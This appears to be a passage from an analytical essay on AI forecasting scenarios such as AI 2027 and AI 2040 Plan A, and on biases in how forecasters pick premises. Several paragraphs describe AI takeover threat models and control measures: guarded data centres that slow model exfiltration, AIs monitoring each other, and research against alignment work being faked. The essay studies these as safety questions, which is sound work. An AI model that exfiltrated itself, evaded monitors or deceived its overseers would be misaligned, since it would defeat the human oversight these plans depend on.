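Epoch recommends defining one technology precisely, stating how many AIs there are and what they can do, and then estimating how long they would need to build it. It suggests starting with AIs that are no better than top human experts. If a billion of those could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could as well. Epoch knows of just one public analysis of this type, Damon Binder's study of solar power built by robots, which found that capacity could double within weeks. A similar study of virus detectors or secure software would test Buterin's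 second step much better than a scenario's general progress can.

Engineers have sometimes reasoned successfully about machines long before anyone could build them. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Epoch admits that it selected successful examples and that the failures might look much worse. The rocket example also shows that decades can pass between a sound design and a working machine.

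### AI 2027's pace so far

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project scored its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable ones at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure averages over categories such as computing and revenue. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

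An article on the blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65% figure depends too much on benchmarks and data centres. It notes that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% as much as they had predicted. A reply from the AI 2027 side points out that AI companies' revenue has since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI valuable, but the scenario's takeover depends on faster research, so the 17% figure is more relevant for early 2026.

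The forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. In the February grading, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If the new forecast is right, defenders have about as little time as they do in the table above.

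The competition has turned out closer than AI 2027 predicted. The forecasters now estimate that the best American company leads by zero to two months, not the scenario's three to nine. That meets one of Kokotajlo's conditions for greater optimism, at least before research speeds up dramatically. In response, the group wrote a new scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two strong rivals enter 2027 a month behind OpenBrain. A close competition makes Buterin's world of several comparable AIs more likely, but it doesn't show that any of them would be trustworthy.

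### Evidence on attack and defence

The February grading describes AI as already very strong at helping human hackers. It also lists the prediction about biological weapons as on track, because OpenAI had raised its models' biological risk rating to "High" and Anthropic had moved to a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Both companies acted because of what their models might help people do, so these changes are evidence about attack and show very little about whether defence is keeping up.

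In computer security, an attacker can use a newly discovered flaw straight away, while a defender has to write a patch and get it onto every vulnerable machine. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack, but the attack still spread worldwide that May through computers that hadn't installed it. Buterin cites a falling rate of bugs in carefully written software as evidence, but that rate doesn't measure this delay. A better test of relative progress would compare how long attackers take to exploit a new flaw with how long most machines take to receive the patch.

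In biology, there is more evidence of worry than of measured progress. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reports that almost every AI leader its journalists ask in private most fears that someone will use AI to create a pathogen before detection and prevention are ready. Axios considers this plausible but not likely. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and specialists, in which an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. The exercises exposed gaps in capabilities and problems with institutions, but they can't show whether these weaknesses in the response are growing faster than the threat.

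Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, doubts that defences generally arrive in time. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. This example is weak evidence about defence against pandemics, but it does show that people don't always build the protections they could.

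Governments do sometimes act. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that the United States now had a national policy on nucleic acid screening, the practice of checking synthetic DNA and RNA orders for dangerous sequences. Some suppliers had screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade.

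## Whether assumptions are chosen to fit a preferred story

Buterin objects that in AI 2027, attackers' technology advances rapidly while defenders' technology stays the same. This is an example of a common charge against forecasts of advanced AI, that forecasters pick whichever rates of progress give them the story they want. Critics make this charge against both optimists and pessimists, but they can mean several things by it, and the evidence they need depends on which they mean.

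### What the charge can mean

A forecaster may choose a premise because she has the tools to analyse it. An economist can say far more about workers with human minds than about software unlike any mind we know, so she writes about the workers. This reason for choosing a premise is the easiest to prove, because forecasters often admit it. It is also fairly harmless, as long as nobody thinks the premise is more likely because it can be analysed at length.

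Forecasters may instead choose a premise because it makes a striking story. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, says the scenario's vivid flourishes remind him of a thriller. But vivid writing doesn't show that the forecasters chose their dates for dramatic effect. To establish that, a critic would need to show that the story departs from the forecasters' own estimates in ways that make it more exciting.

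Some forecasters want a particular conclusion, such as one that supports a policy or that colleagues will find respectable. The best evidence of this would be a forecast that stays the same when new information should change it. If a forecaster learns that algorithms improve twice as fast as he had assumed, and then revises an unrelated number to keep his forecast date the same, he probably chose the date first.

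Finally, a forecaster may judge progress in one technology by a stricter standard than he applies to another. Critics can show this without knowing his motives, by comparing what he accepts as evidence of progress in each. Scott Alexander, for example, complained that Hanson questioned AI researchers but apparently no neuroscientists.

### How AI 2040 gives alignment time to catch up

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They openly want its ending and call the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", though they think it plausible enough to aim for. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

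In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains how the delay works. The United States and China agree to track down AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies keep training stronger models in the early 2030s, under a limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts, and billions of copies of these AIs work on alignment.

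Nobody has to trust the copies at first, because they run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Early research is meant to make them honest enough to do good alignment work without faking it. Around 2040, governments give AIs they now consider aligned the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

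The delay alone would not be enough, because alignment researchers use AI too. Slowing AI down could also slow their work, leaving alignment as far behind as before. Plan A tries to change the relative rate of progress by holding AI capabilities constant while alignment research continues. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish that research in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could do it in a few years if they weren't deceiving anyone.

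Much therefore depends on the years with human-level AIs. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, a team member said the hope was that many people with access to such AIs for many years would make progress on how to hand over to them safely, but wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

The governments can't wait forever, because the agreement might collapse or somebody might build dangerous AI on the missing 1.5% of chips. Alexander reports that the team expects such a secret project to need more than a decade. That estimate depends heavily on how research progress scales with computing power. If progress is proportional to computing power, a job that would take all the world's AI chips one year would take 1.5% of them 67 years. If it grows with the square root, the job would take about eight. The secret project could also use the methods that everyone else has to publish under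 the plan.

### Ngo's critique and the replies

The AI Futures Project had paid the AI researcher Richard Ngo as a part-time consultant for about a year, mostly to criticise drafts of the scenario. It also paid him to write up his remaining objections for publication at the launch. Ngo disclosed this and warned readers not to treat him as fully unbiased, but said the project hadn't reviewed his text. Since he was criticising his own client, the payment was more likely to make him understate his objections than exaggerate them.

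Ngo calls AI 2040 an "optimistic forecast", halfway between a prediction and a set of recommendations. Readers can't easily tell whether the authors included an event because they want it, expect it, or found it the best believable outcome. His main example is the date in the title. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the handover comes in 2040. Ngo would want this to happen far more slowly, so that ordinary people could understand it and consent. If the authors agree but think a slower handover is politically impossible, he wants them to say so.

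Ngo has the same difficulty with the rest of the pace. The authors describe the slowdown as producing five centuries of progress in five years, and he doubts that anyone wants that. He advised them to remove every date after the agreement with China, because nobody can know how quickly alignment research will go or what citizens will vote for.

Alexander's introduction supports part of this criticism. He says that America is wise and farsighted "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably. This rule makes it clear that American decisions are wishes and Chinese ones are forecasts, but it doesn't cover the speed of research. Alexander also says that superintelligence follows soon after the handover only for "narrative flow", and that if the AIs asked for until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long. A reader of the scenario could easily have taken the timing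 for a forecast or a recommendation.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), replies that anyone telling a story has to choose one path, and that critics would have mocked a scenario without dates. He says its writers would also prefer a slower handover. Larsen answers by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts of the scenario from the realistic ones. This deals with the problem for people who read the supplement, but many will remember only the title.

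Ngo also thinks the team accepts a sudden jump in AI capability too readily, since AI has so far affected the world much less than one might expect from its test scores. Kokotajlo was much less sympathetic to this objection. He pointed to forecasts he has published since 2021, which he considers accurate overall, though he admits he overestimated AI persuasion. He also argued that AI is already having an important real-world effect by speeding up AI companies' own research. His record is a good reason to take his forecasts seriously, but it doesn't prove that the next few years will go as he expects.

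Another way to keep forecasts and wishes apart is to leave out all policy intervention, as the British government's science office did in *AI Scenarios 2030* so that officials could use the scenarios to test policies. That wouldn't have worked for AI 2040, because its authors wanted to find out what their own policy would require. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo calls this kind of test "scenario scrutiny". It showed at least one serious problem, that the agreement needed verification technology that didn't exist. The authors then added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it.

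In a forecast, that would clearly have been choosing a premise to reach an ending, but it is sensible in a plan because the authors had discovered something governments would need to do first. Whether the charge is damaging depends on what the author claims about the premise.

### Hanson, AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Hanson openly says he finds ems convenient because they would have human minds, which lets him apply ordinary economics and psychology to them. He defends *The Age of Em* as a conditional analysis. That is a good answer to the complaint that he picked a tractable subject, but it doesn't address Alexander's complaint about his evidence.

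Hanson expects employers to copy the few hundred most productive people many times. Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, asked why employers wouldn't choose extremely docile workaholics, which would make the em world more like a slave society than the lively one Hanson describes. Hanson thinks employers want many traits besides docility, and that complex jobs need initiative. He may be right, but Caplan's objection is fair because it starts from Hanson's own premise of intense selection. It applies even though Hanson's analysis is conditional on ems, because it concerns how ems would behave.

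AI 2027 makes a stronger claim than *The Age of Em*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that at each point the scenario followed the team's best guess about what would happen next. The whole story can still be unlikely. If each of ten steps had a 60% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Some evidence suggests that AI 2027's date made the story more striking. Kokotajlo's own median at publication was 2028, a year later than the one in the title. But one year is a small difference given how uncertain he was, and AI 2040 moved the default date to 2030, which a team that only wanted drama is unlikely to have chosen. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team wanted its scenarios to cover different years, and that 2030 was Larsen's median but later than his own.

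A more important choice was the shape of the curve. One of the models behind AI 2027 considers the length of task that AI can complete and allows each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, all the later ones together with it take

*d* + 0.9*d* + 0.81*d* + … = 10*d*.

With *d* = 4.5, the task length becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it started at a minute or a day. The forecasters also gave weight to ordinary exponential growth, under which the task length never becomes infinite. They had reasons to expect acceleration, since AI can help with AI research, but readers who looked only at the starting data would miss the assumption that mattered most. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says that faster-than-exponential growth seems to be happening. It is hard to tell, however, because the best systems have become too good for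 the tests, which come from the research group METR.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a much slower path in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption can take decades even when invention is quick. For example, factories needed about forty years to get large gains from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of AI in important jobs, partly because poorly controlled systems would make too many costly mistakes.

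Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends partly on whether governments follow their advice. They want regulation to strengthen firms' incentives to keep people in control, and to make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse. If governments removed such rules to speed up adoption, AI might spread faster and under less control than they describe. They acknowledge that their thesis is a description, a prediction and a recommendation. Ngo's complaint about AI 2040 therefore largely applies to them too. They need to say how slow adoption would be if nobody took their advice.

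Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen about what they agree on. They agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, so much of their disagreement is about whether that will happen.

Critics of AI 2040 have been accused of this too. Mowshowitz notes that people who consider controls on chips authoritarian mostly don't expect superintelligence soon, and he suspects they reject the prospect because they want to go on worrying about governments. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because someone who sincerely doubts that superintelligence is near also has good reason to dislike expensive controls on computing. Mowshowitz concedes that the two opinions may have a common cause. One critic, Ramez Naam, does say he would change his mind if he saw a believable model of how software alone could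 improve explosively despite the diminishing returns he sees in AI research.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Even a forecaster with no preferred ending can mislead readers by adding detail. Each added detail makes a story less likely to be true in full, but often makes it seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension. An invasion and a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension, because they are one of the ways a suspension could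 happen.

The suspension was easier to imagine because the invasion gave a cause for it. The stolen model and the 6–4 committee vote in AI 2027 may make an AI takeover easier to imagine in the same way.

Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error of rating a detailed story as more likely than one part of it. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a survey of adult men. When they asked what percentage had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men were in each group, 25% did. A forecaster could therefore ask readers to picture 100 futures and say in how many an AI company steals a rival's model, and then in how many of those the rest of the story follows.

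Splitting a possibility into parts can also make people judge it more likely. In a 1994 study, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death. On average, the students put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58%. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73%.

Philip Tetlock found a similar effect among experts (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). He had specialists on Canada and Japan work through detailed scenarios, such as the ways Quebec might or might not leave Canada, and estimate how likely each possible future was. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Tetlock's "foxes", who drew on many different ideas, were more prone to this than his "hedgehogs", who relied on one big idea. The foxes were usually the better forecasters, but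 they could imagine how almost any scenario might come true.

This matters for people who read several AI scenarios to be fair to all of them. They might end up giving 60% to an early takeover, 50% to a negotiated slowdown and 40% to decades of ordinary adoption. These add up to 150%, which is impossible if only one of them can happen. Scaling the figures down to total 100% gives 40%, 33% and 27%, which still leaves no probability for futures that nobody has written about.

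### Do forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes?

One popular version of the charge is that people predict the technology they hope for will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes, who had noticed it in her colleagues' predictions about uploading, and the journalist Joel Garreau. Someone who hopes that AI will cure ageing, for example, has a motive to expect it before he dies.

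In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea that people predict human-level AI will arrive shortly before their own expected deaths. They compared the dates in 95 predictions with each predictor's life expectancy and found no such cluster. Over a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'.

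Comparing forecasts with forecasters' ages is a better test of the Maes–Garreau law than counting how many people expect to live to see AI. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who both say "in 20 years" will probably both expect to be alive then, but neither has adjusted the date to fit a lifespan. Under the law, the older person should give a much shorter wait.

The result is good evidence against one particular motive, but it doesn't rule out others. Some predictors may have chosen a wait of about twenty years because it is short enough to interest an audience and long enough that few people will check. The test can't distinguish this from the possibility that they had very little idea when AI would arrive and settled on a middling number.

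### Multiplying too many steps

A forecaster who knows that detail inflates probability may try to correct for it by listing everything that has to happen and multiplying. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They wanted to know whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and estimated the chance of each step on the condition that the earlier ones had succeeded:

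| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production expand massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI-caused delays don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
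| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The arithmetic is correct, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't assume that the steps are independent. But the table covers only one path to AGI. If AGI arrived with fewer robots, or ran so efficiently that chip production didn't need to expand much, that future would count as a failure in the table.

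Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI could do without each of three things: fast learning, robots and the expansion of chips and power. The 40% for learning then becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. The 60% for robots becomes 80%, and the 46% for chips and power becomes 73%. The final estimate rises from 0.4% to 1.5%, which is still low, mainly because of the 16% for running costs. Raising that to 50% as well gives 4.6%.

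So the neglected alternatives don't explain the whole result, and someone who accepts the 16% should still think AGI by 2043 unlikely. People also find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have succeeded. If AGI already existed, learned quickly and cost less than a worker, investors would be desperate to build chip factories, so 46% looks too low. Small errors of this kind compound over ten steps. If each step had a 90% chance, the chance of all ten succeeding would be 35%.

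Readers can overestimate the chance of an outcome when it is presented as a vivid story, because they forget how many things have to go right. They can underestimate it when it is presented as a long checklist, because they forget how many other ways there are to reach the same result.

### Does the motive matter?

Someone accused of choosing convenient premises can correctly reply that having a motive to believe a premise doesn't make it false. Hanson might enjoy writing about ems and still be right that they will come first, and a company that profits from AI might be right about how fast AI is improving.

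A forecaster's motive affects how much readers should learn from his opinion. Suppose a reader gives a premise a 20% chance, then hears an expert endorse it. If the expert would endorse such a premise 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the endorsement triples the odds and raises the reader's probability to 43%. If he would endorse it 90% of the time whether or not it was true, because he likes what follows from it, his endorsement isn't evidence either way and the probability stays at 20%. Readers can still judge any measurements or checkable arguments he gives without trusting him.

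James Pethokoukis goes further in *Superintelligence soon* (2026). Jurors may disregard all the testimony of a witness who lies about one material fact, and he suggests something similar for scenarios because he finds AI 2040's economics weak. The economics is certainly extreme, with each American's yearly payment from the government rising from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But a bad forecast isn't a lie, and it discredits only the conclusions that depend on it. The case for slowing AI down doesn't depend on those payments. Mowshowitz also finds the growth figures too optimistic and thinks the plan survives without them.

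### A test for relative progress

Readers can check most of this without guessing at anyone's motives:

1. State the chance that the scenario, or something close to it, will happen without assuming its premises.
2. Apply one rule of progress to every technology in it, and ask for a reason wherever the author makes an exception.
3. Change the relative rate that matters most, in both directions.
4. See which conclusions survive.

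AI 2040 does well to state how likely its plan is. According to 80,000 Hours, it gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world follows something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people won't solve the problems in time.

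The scenario also applies its rule of progress fairly evenly. If AIs can do alignment research very quickly, they can also help a secret project build dangerous AI, and better chips and algorithms will make such a project cheaper. The scenario includes such a project, and Alexander gives improving technology as a reason not to wait more than a few decades. The scenario gives other routes less attention. When a reader asked why brain–computer interfaces don't change the story, one of the scenario's authors replied that they probably wouldn't raise intelligence by as much as the reader supposed. So there was a reason for giving the interfaces less attention, and Bostrom reached a similar view about them.

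The relative rate that matters most is how far the slowdown also slows alignment research. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Suppose alignment would need three or six years of research at the pace of an all-out race, so that it would be late in a race that lasted one year. With ten years available, the result depends on how much slower alignment research becomes:

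| Alignment research becomes | If it needed 3 years | If it needed 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| No slower | 3 years, in time | 6 years, in time |
| 2 times slower | 6 years, in time | 12 years, late |
| 4 times slower | 12 years, late | 24 years, late |
| 10 times slower, like AI itself | 30 years, late | 60 years, late |

If alignment takes longer, the recommendation to slow down is easier to defend than the 2040 date. If alignment needed 12 years, governments could extend the pause, which Plan A allows them to do indefinitely. If it needed 24 years, they would be relying on the agreement to last and the secret project to fail, and if it needed 60, the plan would probably collapse first. So 2040 is a safe date only if the pause slows capability much more than it slows alignment.

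The recommendation also depends on superintelligence being close. If it is not, governments would impose inspections and restrictions for little benefit. Buterin, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, is unsure whether it is close. He proposes that both sides agree now on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an unusually severe pandemic. People who expect ordinary progress could accept because they don't expect these events to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to it, because people have already ignored many warning signs that they once thought obvious.
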